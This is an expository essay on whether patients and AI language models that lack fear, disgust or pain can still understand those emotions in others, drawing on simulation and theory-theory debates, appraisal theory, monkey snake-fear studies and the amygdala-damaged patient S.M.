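# Understanding human fear, disgust and distress without having them: what patients and AI systems show

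## What it means to understand an emotion one does not have

People spend much of their social life working out what others feel, what caused the feeling and what it will lead them to do. Psychologists call this ability mentalizing, mindreading or theory of mind. Most people who use it have had the emotions they attribute to others, but a few patients feel no fear, no disgust or no pain. Large language models, AI systems that learn from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, have neither the evolutionary history nor the upbringing that gives people these responses. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about what it means to understand an emotion, and the answer partly determines whether such a patient or system can still recognise fear and disgust in others, foresee them and respond to them well.

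In *Operation of the Laws of Sympathetic Magic in Disgust and Other Domains*, Rozin, Millman and Nemeroff (1986) had people taste some juice and rate how much they liked it. The experimenter told them that a dried, dead cockroach was sterile and safe, put it into the cup, took it out and asked for a second rating. Liking fell from about 120 to about 20 on a 200-millimetre line, according to the textbook account in Penn State's *Chapter 10*. It did not change when the experimenter used a plastic birthday candle instead of the cockroach. Paul Rozin later repeated the demonstration with orange juice during a talk at the University of Pennsylvania, and nobody in the room would take a sip, according to Time's *why we get disgusted*.

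An agent without disgust could not predict this recoil from the juice's chemistry, since the juice is as clean as before. Its taste would not help much either, because *Body psyche and culture* (Haidt, 1997) traces disgust mainly to ideas about what a thing is or where it has been. The drinkers' own opinions are also a poor guide. They often know that their reluctance is irrational, and according to *Head versus heart*, a later article on the same effect, they laugh at themselves or almost apologise for it.

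The agent needs to know a few odd facts. This person is disgusted by cockroaches but not by candles. Brief contact with a cockroach is enough to make the juice disgusting, by a rule that Rozin and his colleagues call contagion: "once in contact, always in contact." Sterilising the insect does not prevent the disgust, at least in people who think that something other than a physical residue passes into the juice. A related rule, similarity, makes people reject good fudge shaped like dog faeces. Some of this is inborn in people and some of it learned, but an agent could in principle get all of it from reading. A human onlooker does not need these facts listed, because she can imagine drinking from the glass herself and feel slightly sick.

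### Theory and simulation

Reading up on the rules and feeling slightly sick correspond to the two main accounts of how anyone understands another mind. Theory-theory is the view that people apply general knowledge of how minds work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) describes this knowledge as laws that connect a person's mental states with what she perceives, what she does and her other mental states. For example, if she wants an outcome and believes that an action will bring it about, then, other things being equal, she will decide on that action. A law for the juice might be that if something that disgusts a person has touched her food, then, other things being equal, she will refuse the food. Few people could recite such laws, and theory-theorists do not expect them to, because they think the knowledge is tacit.

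Researchers who think people understand minds by using a theory disagree about where that theory comes from. Alison Gopnik and Henry Wellman think children build it roughly as scientists do, collecting evidence and revising hypotheses with general-purpose learning machinery. Peter Carruthers and other nativists think its core matures from an innate module. An agent that never had a human childhood might learn much the same theory from the evidence if Gopnik and Wellman are right, but would need a substitute for the module if the nativists are right. Some philosophers doubt that a theory is involved at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* describes one alternative, which traces the ability to understand other minds to special kinds of narrative practice.

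Simulation theory, which Robert Gordon and Jane Heal each put forward in 1986, holds that people understand someone else by re-creating that person's mental state in themselves and attributing the result to that person. Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols use an aeroplane to illustrate the contrast between applying a theory and running a simulation. An engineer can predict how the aeroplane will behave in bad weather by calculating from aerodynamic theory or by testing a model in a wind tunnel. According to simulation theory, people use their own minds as the model for other minds. Simulation theorists consider this the simpler account, because people already have the machinery for making decisions and feeling disgust and would not need to store a separate body of information about how it behaves.

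Alvin Goldman, the theory's best-known defender, breaks the process into three stages. The onlooker imagines the cockroach in her own glass, and a faint disgust arises. She notices this state and classifies it as disgust. Then she judges that the other person is disgusted. (Gordon thinks the middle stage unnecessary: on his account the onlooker becomes the other person in imagination, much as an actor becomes a character, and in doing so already represents how things are for him.)

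Simulation is prone to egocentric errors, because a simulator by default attributes her own state to the other person. She has to hold back her own beliefs and preferences wherever the two of them differ, which takes effort and often fails. People who know something, for instance, tend to assume that others know it too. Simulation theorists cite such errors as evidence for their theory, because it predicts them. An agent without disgust would make an extreme error of this kind. If it imagined itself in front of the glass, it would find nothing wrong with the juice and predict that the other person would take a sip.

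Goldman also distinguishes two kinds of simulation, and *Two Mechanisms for Simulating Other Minds* makes much the same distinction. Deliberate imagining is usually conscious and voluntary, and it needs no stimulus, so a person can imagine the state of mind of someone in another city. Mirroring is automatic and usually unconscious. Seeing an emotion in someone else activates part of the machinery that produces the same emotion in the observer.

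Disgust supplies some of the best evidence for mirroring, because researchers can induce it in a brain scanner. *Evidence for mirror systems in emotions* (Bastiaansen, Thioux and Keysers, 2009) reviews the experiments. In a 2003 study, volunteers inhaled foul odours through a mask and watched films of an actor sniffing at a glass and looking disgusted. Activity in the two conditions overlapped in the left anterior insula, a fold of cortex that deals with taste and the state of the internal organs, and in the cortex next to it. A later study found a similar overlap with unpleasant tastes. In an experiment on pain, a woman lay in the scanner while a symbol on a screen indicated when her romantic partner was receiving a painful stimulus. The symbol alone activated parts of the network that responded when she was hurt. Knowing what is happening to someone can therefore be enough to produce a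 shared response, even without seeing their face.

This evidence has limits. The smallest unit in such a scan is a cube of tissue about three millimetres across, and two conditions can activate the same cube while engaging different neurons within it. Bastiaansen and colleagues also find no reliable mapping between particular emotions and particular brain regions, which is a problem for the idea that each emotion has its own mirroring region. And an overlap does not show that mirroring produces the understanding. In the related debate about how people understand one another's actions, several critics argue that the observer first works out what the other person is trying to do, and the mirroring follows.

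### When the simulator is built differently

In 1987 Daniel Dennett objected that simulation theory is theory-theory in disguise. If he pretends to be a suspension bridge and wonders what he will do when the wind blows, his answer depends on his knowledge of physics. He asked why pretending to have another person's beliefs should be any different. Heal and Goldman agreed that simulating something radically unlike oneself requires a theory of that thing. But they replied that people are alike in the relevant ways, so one person can simulate another by running her own mental processes and using the result, without a theory to guide her. She doesn't even need to know that the two of them are alike.

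This exchange was about human beings, but it also applies directly to an agent that lacks an emotion. An agent without disgust is in roughly the same position toward disgusted people as Dennett is toward the bridge. Heal and Goldman's reply implies that such an agent needs a theory, however much it resembles people in other ways. On this view, a language model that has read millions of accounts of disgust and makes believe that it is disgusted would be drawing on its knowledge of disgusted people.

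Simulation theorists disagree about whether a make-believe state that closely resembles real disgust counts as simulation. On Goldman's definition, one mental state simulates another if it resembles it in significant respects and serves one of its functions by doing so. Susan Hurley thought this definition was too broad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates her point with the imaginary Rosanna the Super-Reasoner, who produces a perfect mental image of a banana without using her visual system, by reasoning from a detailed knowledge of how vision works. Her image resembles what another person sees, but she arrived at it in the way theory-theory describes. Hurley therefore required reuse, meaning that the same kind of mechanism has to produce both the original state and the copy. Goldman answered that reuse isn't enough either, since someone who uses his visual system to picture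 the Golden Gate Bridge is not simulating a person who sees a banana. Many theorists now require both resemblance and reuse. By that standard, an AI system with an internal state much like disgust would not be simulating disgust, unless the mechanism that produced the state also produced some disgust of the system's own.

Most researchers now hold a mixed view, on which people both theorise and simulate, but when they do each is still an open question. Heal thinks that we simulate steps that make rational sense and use theory for mere causes and effects. We can work out what a man will do if he wants sushi and believes a certain restaurant sells it by reasoning as he would, but to predict how a drug will affect him, we have to know what it does to people. The recoil from the juice is hard to fit into this division. The drinkers themselves say that it makes no rational sense, so Heal's view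 would assign it to theory. Yet a person with ordinary disgust can foresee it by imagining the glass at her lips, with no information about cockroaches and no theory of contagion. Goldman's version of the mixed view has less trouble with such cases because it includes automatic mirroring.

### What each view predicts

Gregory Currie and Ian Ravenscroft suggested finding out how much a mental faculty contributes to a task by looking at what happens when the faculty is missing. Agents without fear or disgust provide natural tests of this kind, and the theories predict different results.

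Simple simulation theory, which holds that people attribute emotions only by re-creating them, makes the riskier prediction that someone who cannot feel disgust should also fail to recognise it in others. She would have no re-created feeling to classify and attribute, but she should still recognise joy and mistaken beliefs. Goldman and Sripada argued in 2005 that patients do show these paired deficits in feeling and recognising an emotion, but the evidence from patients as a whole is mixed.

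Theory-theory predicts no deficit in recognising an emotion one lacks, provided that the agent can learn the relevant knowledge in some other way. That may be difficult. People who feel disgust gather evidence about it every day without effort, while someone who has never felt it depends on what others show and say, and others may leave out what seems obvious to them. Theory-theory is therefore compatible with some deficits. It could also explain why a patient loses both the feeling and the ability to recognise it, by supposing that the brain injury destroyed the knowledge too. An agent that demonstrably has the knowledge and still cannot recognise the emotion would be a more serious problem for the theory. A person who feels no disgust but recognises it well would be an equally serious problem for simple simulation theory.

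On the mixed view, an agent without disgust might be poor at recognizing it in faces, where people rely on quick mirroring, but good at inferring it from a story about a cockroach in a glass, where general knowledge is enough. This view fits a wide range of results, perhaps too wide. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, simulation theorists have never given a principled account of how large an impairment in mindreading must be to count as significant.

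Gordon argues that an agent unable to simulate others could not represent mental states as such, because seeing something as having a mind means seeing it as another "I", someone whose place one could imagine being in. Even if he is right about the concept of a mind, the practical consequences are unclear. Such an agent might still predict and explain behaviour well with a theory of internal states, without thinking of them as the states of a subject.

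### Knowing a feeling and sharing it

People often use "empathy" for two different things, and an agent that lacks an emotion may have one without the other. Cognitive empathy is knowing what another person feels, and affective empathy is feeling something in response. A nurse who sees that a patient dreads the needle has cognitive empathy, and if her own stomach tightens, she also has affective empathy. Zaki and Ochsner (2012) review evidence that sharing experiences and mentalizing are separable routes to empathy, and *Therapeutic modulation of empathy*, a 2026 review, concludes that illness or treatment can selectively affect one of them.

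Psychologist François Quesque told The Transmitter, in *The case for redefining 'theory of mind'*, that he counts more than 40 definitions of empathy in current use. He and 44 other experts spent six years agreeing on a common lexicon. *Defining key concepts for mental state attribution* (Quesque, Apperly and colleagues, 2024) reserves "empathy" for the ability to experience others' affective states while telling them apart from one's own, a definition that 82.5% of the panel accepted. It recommends replacing "cognitive empathy" with "mentalizing", with 85% agreement, and defines "theory of mind" as one of several ways of mentalizing, the one that uses folk knowledge about minds. Reviews still speak of cognitive and affective empathy, and these older terms are useful for comparing patients with machines because they name both halves of empathy.

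The distinction between affective and cognitive empathy is separate from the one between simulation and theory. Simulation and theory are ways of reaching a judgement about someone, whereas affective empathy is a response that may or may not lead to one. A baby who cries because other babies are crying shares a feeling without judging anything. A poker player may simulate an opponent's fear and attribute it correctly, yet have no fellow feeling. *What is empathy for?*, a philosophical essay, likewise argues that "empathise" and "simulate" are not interchangeable, and that empathy would have a role to play even if simulation theory were false. An agent that feels nothing lacks affective empathy by definition, but one has to test whether it has cognitive empathy.

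### From the event to the emotion

An agent that relies on knowledge to understand fear needs more than a list of frightening things, since the same dog frightens one person and delights another. Appraisal theory offers something more general. Moors, Ellsworth and colleagues, in *Appraisal theories of emotion*, define appraisal as a process that detects and assesses what the environment means for a person's well-being. In most versions of the theory, this includes assessing whether an event matters to the person's concerns (relevance), whether it furthers or obstructs them (congruence), how certain the person is about it (certainty), who or what caused it (agency) and whether the person can do anything about it (control, or coping potential). The link between appraisals and emotions is supposed to be stable, even though the same event can cause different emotions in different people.

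Suppose a woman lives alone, and at two in the morning a neighbour hammers on her door and shouts that he will make her regret complaining about his music. The event matters to her, it obstructs what she wants, another person is causing it, and she has no doubt that he means it. Her lock is broken and her phone is dead, so she can do nothing. She is afraid, which fits the pattern the psychologist Richard Lazarus proposed for fear, in which an event is relevant, obstructive and hard to cope with. If she had a solid lock and a working phone, only her control over the situation would be different, and she would probably be furious instead.

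In the psychologist Klaus Scherer's appraisal profiles, which Penn State's *Chapter 4* reproduces, fear and rage both go with highly sudden events and irritation does not. In this respect, rage is more like fear than irritation is.

The evidence is less clear-cut than the example. Outside a textbook, appraisals seldom change one at a time. A good lock, for example, makes the woman safer as well as more powerful. According to the summary of a Belgian research project, *The influence of control on emotions*, some experiments find that control determines whether people feel anger or fear, but others find that it changes how strong or pleasant an emotion is, possibly because the experimenters manipulated different kinds of control. In *The Appraisal Basis of Anger*, Kuppens, Van Mechelen and colleagues asked people to recall unpleasant situations in which one component of anger, such as unfairness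 or another person's blame, was present or absent. Blaming someone else was specific to anger, but no single component was necessary or sufficient for it. An agent that uses appraisals should therefore expect only tendencies, and it needs to consider several appraisals at once. Roseman combines seven to distinguish 17 emotions.

This reasoning does not require the agent to feel anything. According to *Appraisal Processes in Emotion*, one can predict people's emotions from how they interpret their circumstances, and their interpretation from their emotions. Someone who sees that the woman is terrified can guess that she thinks the door will not hold. The agent does need to understand her point of view, because her fear depends on her own appraisals. If she wrongly believes that the lock is broken, she will be afraid even though the door is secure.

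Disgust fits the scheme less well. Control and agency have little to do with disgust at the cockroach, and Penn State lists separate appraisals for disgust at food: that something may enter the mouth, that it is offensive, and that it has contaminated what it touched. These appraisals are often automatic and sometimes wrong, which appraisal theorists allow for. Many of them distinguish appraisals that a person works out by rule from those that arise through learned associations. The two seem to conflict in the drinkers, who can conclude that the juice is safe and still not want it.

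### Facts about an emotion and what it is like

An agent that had mastered all of this might still lack something. Thomas Nagel argued that complete knowledge of the physical facts about a bat's perceptual system would leave out certain facts about the bat's experiences, because one can grasp those only from the bat's own point of view. Frank Jackson's version, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* entry, concerns Mary, a neurophysiologist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and learned every physical fact about colour vision from a black-and-white screen. When she leaves the room, she seems to learn something new, namely what it is like to see colours. Jackson concluded that physicalism, the view that everything is physical, is false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism* reports that he changed his mind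 in the late 1990s. Philosophers who reject the argument still disagree about where it goes wrong. Predicting other people may not require settling the dispute. Before leaving the room, Mary could work out that drivers will brake at a red light and that shoppers will pass over the green tomatoes. If someone told her about the juice, she could foresee the recoil in the same way, whether or not she had ever felt disgust. She would lack acquaintance with the feeling, but she would not need it to make the prediction. However, Mary knows every physical fact, while a real agent knows only some of them, and having the feeling could be an easy way to fill in the rest.

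### Four questions for the cases

"Understanding" an emotion covers several abilities, and an agent may have some but not others. Four questions distinguish these abilities, and each can be asked of a patient or a machine.

1. Does the agent know what the emotion is and what causes it? Someone who can explain that disgust guards the mouth, and that it spreads by contact, has this much. Theory-theory and simulation theory can both allow that an agent without the emotion might learn it from books.

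2. Does it recognise the emotion when someone expresses it, in a face, a voice or a written message? Simple simulation theory stakes most on this question, since it is here that mirroring is supposed to do its work.

3. Does it predict the emotion from an event alone, with no expression visible? The agent learns that a sterile cockroach has been in the juice and has to say how the drinker will feel before he reacts. This requires appraisals, or at least good rules, and knowledge of the person. It also matters who supplies the right answer. The drinker knows what he felt, while an onlooker can only judge from outside, and an agent may match the onlookers well and the drinker badly.

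4. Does it respond fittingly? Faced with a guest who will not touch the glass, a host can explain once more that the insect was sterile, or quietly pour a fresh drink. Both hosts may have recognised the disgust, and both may have seen it coming. Whether the response fits depends also on what the agent wants for the other person, since someone who can tell exactly what frightens a child can use the knowledge to comfort the child or to torment it.

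## How much of fear and disgust is inborn and how much is learned

An agent that lacks fear and disgust has to learn about them from those who have them, and what it can learn depends on how people acquire them. If children pick up a fear by watching and listening to others, the agent could in principle study what they saw and heard. An inborn tendency is harder for the agent to study, because nobody needs to teach it and few people can explain it. Snake fear is the best-documented case, since researchers can raise monkeys that have never seen a snake.

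### How monkeys come to fear snakes

PsychTable's *Wariness Around Snakes* summarises a 1980 study in which the psychologist Susan Mineka and two colleagues compared ten wild-reared rhesus monkeys with ten raised in laboratories. They put food on the far side of a real, toy or model snake and watched whether each monkey would approach the food. Most of the wild-reared monkeys showed considerable fear, but most of the laboratory-reared ones reacted only mildly. Mineka's group suspected that wild monkeys learn the fear from one another. Few would survive learning it from a bite, given how many cobras and other poisonous snakes live in India.

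Researchers tested whether monkeys can learn to fear snakes by letting laboratory-reared monkeys watch frightened ones. *Generalization of socially transmitted and instructed avoidance* describes the first experiment, in which monkeys with no fear of snakes watched their parents react to real and toy snakes. Five of the six observers became afraid too. According to Ohman and Mineka (2001), in *Fears, Phobias, and Preparedness*, the observer need not be related to the frightened monkey or even know it. The monkeys' fear reached its full strength after about eight minutes of watching and had not faded three months later. However, *How observing others influences the subsequent acquisition of fear of bodily sensations* reports that monkeys learned little or no fear from a frightened monkey if they had first seen another monkey behave calmly around snakes.

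In *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys*, Cook and Mineka (1989) tested whether monkeys would learn to fear just anything in this way. They filmed two monkeys reacting with extreme fear to a live snake and a very large toy one. They then edited the footage to replace the snake with a smaller toy snake in one version and brightly coloured silk flowers in the other, so that both versions showed the same monkey reacting in exactly the same way.

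Twenty-two laboratory-reared monkeys watched one version or the other in twelve sessions over three to four weeks. Each session included twelve one-minute scenes of fear, for a total of nearly two and a half hours, though the monkeys paid less attention in the later sessions. Before and after the sessions, the experimenters put toy snakes or flowers in an open box with food on a ledge behind it. They timed how long each monkey took to reach across and recorded twelve signs of fear, such as grimacing or retreating to the back of the cage. Afterward, the monkeys that had watched the snake films hesitated to reach over the toy snakes and were visibly disturbed by them, while those that had watched the flower films reached over the flowers as quickly as before.

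Cook and Mineka then ran a version with a toy crocodile and a toy rabbit, using 20 monkeys. Every monkey saw both toys on film, but the model feared the crocodile in some films and the rabbit in others. Monkeys that saw a model fear the crocodile became afraid of it. Those that saw a model fear the rabbit and stay calm near the crocodile became afraid of neither, so seeing a frightened model was not enough by itself to make monkeys fear the crocodile. In a separate experiment, monkeys learned to use flowers as a signal for food as readily as toy snakes, so the flowers were not too dull to learn about.

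These results are the strongest evidence for *preparedness*, an inherited readiness to learn some fears faster than others because ancestors who learned them quickly were more likely to survive. Martin Seligman proposed it in 1971 to explain why phobias of snakes and heights are common and phobias of hammers and electric sockets are not. The monkeys' fear is not inborn, since they showed little of it before they watched the films, but they seem to inherit a bias about what to become afraid of.

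Graham Davey objected that the films might have biased the comparison between snakes and flowers. Every fearful reaction in them was originally to a snake, and some primates react differently to different predators. If rhesus monkeys have a distinctive fear reaction to snakes, the observers could have found it irrelevant to flowers and rabbits. Ohman and Mineka reply that there is no evidence of such a reaction in rhesus monkeys, and that its existence would strengthen the evolutionary argument anyway. The second reply is weaker, because Davey thought that monkeys could learn the distinctive reaction from their elders. The crocodile result is only weak evidence against his objection, since a crocodile may look enough like a snake. A better test would use film of a monkey reacting to some quite different danger, with the snake and the flowers edited in.

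It is also unclear how the monkeys tell a prepared object from any other. People tend to fear an animal more if they think it is slimy, fast or unpredictable. But the toys were dry and did not move, and the monkeys had never encountered the live animals.

### Snakes, spiders and people

The evidence for preparedness in people is weaker. In experiments that Arne Ohman and his colleagues began in the 1970s, volunteers received mild electric shocks while looking at pictures. The experimenters then stopped the shocks and measured how much the volunteers sweated when they saw the pictures again. A single shock produced a lasting response to a picture of a snake or spider, but even five shocks did not do so for a neutral picture. Adults have heard about snakes all their lives, however, so the difference could come from culture. To test this, other researchers compared snakes and spiders with modern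 dangers. In one experiment, the response to snakes and spiders lasted longer than the response to electric sockets, and in another, the response to snakes lasted longer than the response to guns. But in a third, a picture of a gun pointed at the viewer, paired with a loud noise, worked about as well as a picture of a snake paired with a shock. Ohman and Mineka think the pointed gun was already frightening before it was paired with the noise.

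The basic effect has also been hard to reproduce. A 2018 review counted 27 tests of whether responses to snakes and spiders outlast other learned responses, and only ten gave a statistically significant result. Del Giudice's *Åhs et al.'s (2018) Systematic review on biological preparedness* reanalysed the same studies and concluded that the effect is probably real but much smaller than it first seemed. Without the experiments from Ohman's group, it accounts for roughly 1% of the variation in the responses. A typical study had 54 participants, which gave it a 27% to 54% chance of detecting an effect of that size. Del Giudice adds that preparedness may be too weak to explain phobias.

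Infants have had less time to learn from their culture. Vanessa LoBue, a psychologist at Rutgers University, showed photographs to babies of eight to fourteen months and tracked their eyes. According to BrainFacts' *Becoming Afraid*, the babies noticed snakes faster than flowers but did not cry or seem upset. LoBue concludes that people are born alert to snakes and spiders but not afraid of them, and that this alertness may make it easier to become afraid later. *Snakes elicit specific neural responses in the human infant brain* reports a similar alertness in infants of seven to ten months, whose brains produced a larger electrical response to pictures of snakes than to those of frogs or caterpillars.

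Hoehl, Hellmer and colleagues (2017), in *Itsy Bitsy Spider…*, measured six-month-olds' pupils for signs of arousal as they looked at pictures. Their parents wore opaque glasses so that they could not see the pictures and react to them. The babies' pupils widened by 0.14 millimetres for spiders and 0.03 for flowers of the same colour and brightness. They widened equally for snakes and fish when the same 16 babies saw both, but more for snakes when separate groups saw one or the other (0.29 against 0.17 millimetres). The samples were small, and the spider result might reflect a general interest in animals, because the spiders were compared with flowers.

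Wide pupils can mean interest as well as fear, so Thrasher and LoBue (2016) used a more specific measure, the startle response to a sudden stimulus, which is stronger in frightened people. Babies of six to nine months watched films of snakes or elephants while hearing a happy or a fearful voice, but they startled less during the snake films. Their startles also peaked sooner during those films, which the textbook chapter *Fear, Anxiety, and Stress* takes as a sign that they detected the snakes faster. Hoehl and colleagues find the result hard to interpret, partly because the snake and elephant films differed in colour and brightness. Still, none of the studies covered here shows that babies fear snakes before anyone has taught them to.

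### Bitter tastes, cockroaches and cheese

The inborn part of disgust is easier to see. In the 1970s Jacob Steiner put bitter liquid on the tongues of newborns who had not yet had their first feed, and they gaped and tried to get rid of it. Babies born without most of the forebrain did the same, so the response needs little more than the brainstem. Paul Rozin calls this rejection of a bad taste *distaste*, and reserves *disgust* for reactions like the one to the cockroach in the juice.

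By that definition, very young children have little disgust. In the 1980s, Rozin and his colleagues offered toddlers realistic imitation dog faeces made from peanut butter and smelly cheese. About six in ten of those under two ate it. The idea of contamination seems to come later still. When April Fallon, Rozin and Patricia Pliner asked American children about a drink from which something revolting had been removed, most of those under about seven thought it was fine.

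Using a real cockroach and a real glass of juice, Michael Siegal and David Share found that children recognise contamination at a much earlier age. Most of the Australian three-year-olds they tested said the juice was no longer fit to drink. The two findings may be compatible, because a three-year-old whose parents have told her that insects are dirty and make people ill can apply this rule without feeling sick at the sight of the glass. In that case, young children would for a while resemble an agent that knows about contamination but does not feel disgust at it.

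What disgusts adults depends a good deal on where they grew up. People in Mexico and Thailand eat insects that most people in Britain would refuse, and a ripe blue cheese can revolt someone who did not grow up with it. Some triggers are much more widespread. When Valerie Curtis and Adam Biran collected lists of disgusting things in Africa, India and Europe, bodily wastes and spoiled food appeared repeatedly. This disgust could be inborn, but every culture could also teach it, since parents everywhere keep their children away from faeces. Researchers cannot test this as Mineka tested monkeys' fear of snakes, because they cannot raise children who have never encountered bodily wastes or spoiled food.

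The differences go beyond food. In a 1997 paper, Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues report that Americans also applied the word "disgust" to racists and senseless cruelty, whereas Japanese people more often applied their nearest equivalents to everyday frustrations and failures in dealing with others. This could mean that a single emotion has different triggers in the two countries, or that the two languages group experiences differently and the words don't refer to a single emotion.

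### Are the emotions themselves inborn?

Two schools of emotion research disagree mainly about how much of emotions such as fear and disgust is inborn. Basic-emotion theorists, such as Paul Ekman and Jaak Panksepp, think that evolution produced a small number of distinct emotions. *Basic Emotions in Human Neuroscience* gives the usual list as fear, anger, joy, sadness, surprise and disgust. Lisa Feldman Barrett, who proposed the theory of constructed emotion, denies that these categories are built in. *Naturalistic multimodal emotion data with deep learning can advance the theoretical understanding* explains that, in her theory, signals from the body give a feeling its valence (how pleasant it is) and arousal (how intense it is), and the brain combines these signals with learned concepts and the current situation. If the brain anticipates meeting a bear and how bad an attack would feel, it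 may construct the experience as fear.

Panksepp's best evidence comes from animals. Electrical stimulation of particular sites deep in the brain makes a rat freeze or flee, and the rat will work to switch the current off. This suggests that the current produces something unpleasant as well as the behaviour. Rats that have lost their cortex still play and fight, so these patterns do not seem to depend on anything like a learned concept. Barrett replies that freezing and fleeing are behaviours, not fear itself. A frightened person may freeze, run, attack or sit quietly through a job interview, and someone can run without being afraid.

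Ekman's evidence came from faces. Around 1970 he and Wallace Friesen told short stories to members of the Fore people of New Guinea, who had had little contact with outsiders, and asked them to choose the photograph of a face that matched each story. They mostly chose the face that Americans would have chosen, though they had trouble telling fear from surprise. Constructionists reply that the stories supplied the emotion concepts and the small choice of photographs steered people to the expected answers. They can also cite people who read the faces differently. *The relational ground of emotion* reports that Trobriand Islanders interpreted the supposed fear face as threat or aggression, and that East Asian participants sorted the six Western categories into four. Ekman explained many cultural differences by display rules, which are customs about which feelings to show and which to hide. But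 display rules do little to explain the Trobriand result, because the islanders were interpreting someone else's face rather than hiding a feeling of their own.

The brain evidence can be read as support for either inborn or learned fear. Ohman and Mineka describe an evolved fear module centred on the amygdala, a small structure deep in each temporal lobe. The module reacts automatically and is hard to control by reasoning. *Music Communicates Affects, Not Basic Emotions* objects that the amygdala is also involved in anger, happiness and sadness, and that basic-emotion theorists disagree on which emotions are basic, proposing anywhere from two to ten. This disagreement is a problem for the theory but does not refute it, since biologists can argue over how many species there are without doubting that species exist. Several circuits can run through the same structure, so the amygdala's involvement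 in anger does not show that it lacks a circuit for fear.

Joseph LeDoux, whose experiments on rats helped to map this circuit, now thinks it is a mistake to call it a fear circuit. He distinguishes *defensive survival circuits*, which detect a threat and make the body freeze, sweat or prepare to run, from fear, which is a conscious feeling. The circuits are old and work without awareness. He thinks the feeling arises when the cortex interprets what is happening, using memory and knowledge about danger. He points out that threatening pictures shown too briefly to be seen can make people sweat without reporting any fear. He also argues that drugs which make rats less timid have often disappointed as treatments for anxious people, as one would expect if the drugs act on the defensive circuits but not on the feeling. Panksepp disagreed. He thought that the old circuits generate raw feelings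 by themselves, and cited patients who reported sudden dread when surgeons stimulated the same deep regions. Patients with damage to the amygdala are an important test of both positions.

The two schools are partly answering different questions. Van Heijst, Kret and Ploeger (2023), in *Basic Emotions or Constructed Emotions*, conclude that basic-emotion theories are mostly about how emotions evolved, while Barrett's theory is about what causes an emotion at a given moment. Both schools largely agree that emotions help an animal react well to its situation. The snake experiments don't settle which school is right, because Ekman and Panksepp would expect a bias toward learning to avoid snakes, and the finding that babies are alert to snakes but not afraid of them is consistent with the views of Barrett and LeDoux.

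The disagreement between Barrett and Panksepp matters a great deal for an agent without emotions. If Barrett is right, much of what makes a state fear is a concept that people learn from others, largely through language. Language models acquire emotion concepts from text, so they would have a large part of what a child has to learn, though they would still lack the bodily signals that the child applies the concept to. If Panksepp is right, the central part of fear is older than language, and text can only describe what that part does.

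### What an outsider can find out

If an agent with no inborn biases watched the two edited films, it would probably predict that one group of observing monkeys would fear snakes and the other would fear flowers, because the performances were identical. It would be wrong about the flowers, and it could correct this mistake only with the results or other evidence that monkeys and people fear some things more readily than others.

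Clinicians count phobias, and people write far more about their horror of spiders than about any horror of electric sockets, though sockets are more dangerous to most of them. An agent can learn this pattern from such evidence without sharing the bias or knowing where it came from. It can likewise learn that newborns grimace at bitter tastes and that people freeze or sweat in danger, because all of these responses are visible to an onlooker, even though they are inborn or close to it.

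The learned parts of fear and disgust are more accessible than the inborn parts, because people pass them on in public. They include most of the fear of snakes, though not the readiness to acquire it, and the knowledge of which dogs or streets to avoid. They also include the foods and people that a culture teaches its members to find repulsive, and probably much of the reasoning about contamination. Anyone listening can hear a parent scream at a snake or say "don't touch that, it's dirty." But an agent that felt no distress would not learn from this in quite the way a monkey does. Cook and Mineka noticed that monkeys watching a frightened monkey on a screen seemed distressed themselves, and they treat this distress as what made the snake frightening. The agent could still learn that monkeys run away from snakes, but without acquiring the fear.

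The public record also contains mistakes caused by fear. Ohman and Mineka report that Tomarken, Mineka and Cook showed people 72 slides of snakes or spiders, flowers and mushrooms. A shock, a tone or nothing followed each slide at random. People who were very afraid of snakes or spiders greatly overestimated how often a shock had followed those slides, but they were fairly accurate about the flowers and mushrooms. An agent that believed their estimates would be wrong about the shocks, but the estimates would still help it predict what these people will do next.

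Other effects hardly appear in the record. Adults write nearly everything an agent could read about disgust, and they write from an adult's point of view. An agent that learned from them would predict that a toddler would recoil from the imitation dog faeces, unless it had also read about the toddlers who ate it.

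## Patients who cannot feel fear, disgust or pain

A language model differs from a person in so many ways that its mistakes about fear could have many causes. Mistakes are easier to interpret in a patient who lacks one emotion but is otherwise much like other people. She speaks the same language as her neighbours and grew up with the same stories, so if she misjudges frightened people, her lack of fear is the likely cause. Such patients are very rare, and much of what researchers know about life without fear comes from studying one woman.

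### A woman who walked in front

Urbach-Wiethe disease, a genetic illness, destroyed the amygdala on both sides of the brain in a woman researchers call S.M., but left the surrounding tissue almost untouched. Her IQ is in the low average range, and her language, memory and perception are close to normal.

When S.M. was 44, Feinstein, Adolphs and colleagues tried to frighten her without putting her at much risk, as they describe in *The Human Amygdala and the Induction and Experience of Fear* (2011). They began at an exotic pet shop. S.M. had told them for years that she hated snakes and spiders and tried to avoid them, but she went straight to the snakes. When an employee offered her one, she held it for more than three minutes, rubbing its scales and touching its tongue. She asked 15 times whether she could touch one of the larger snakes, although the employee kept warning her that they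 could bite, and somebody had to stop her from touching a tarantula. She explained her behavior as "curiosity" and never rated her fear above 2 out of 10.

At Halloween the researchers took her to a haunted house in an old sanatorium, along with five women she had never met. S.M. led the way, calling the others to follow her. When actors dressed as monsters tried to scare the group, the other women screamed, but S.M. laughed or tried to start a conversation. She frightened one of the monsters by poking it in the head to find out what it felt like. She rated her fear at 0 throughout, though she said she felt as excited as she would on a rollercoaster.

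She also watched ten clips from frightening films, mixed with clips chosen to produce other emotions. The disgusting clips made her shout with revulsion and the happy ones made her laugh. She felt little or no fear during the frightening ones, but she enjoyed them and asked for the title of one so she could rent it. For three months, she also carried a small computer that prompted her at three random times a day to rate her feelings using 50 emotion words. Over 156 sets of ratings, she consistently gave six words (afraid, scared, fearful, nervous, guilty and ashamed) the lowest possible score, while "fearless" had the highest average.

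Much of this rests on S.M.'s own reports, and the researchers had no healthy person's diary to compare with hers. They also took no bodily measurements in the shop or the haunted house. But her life outside the experiments fits her answers. People have held her up at knifepoint and at gunpoint, and she nearly died in an act of domestic violence. Police reports support her account of these events. She remembers being upset and angry, but not afraid. (People with psychopathy share many of the fear deficits that follow amygdala damage, according to *What can we learn about emotion by studying psychopathy?*, but S.M. has never been convicted of a crime and has been the victim of many.)

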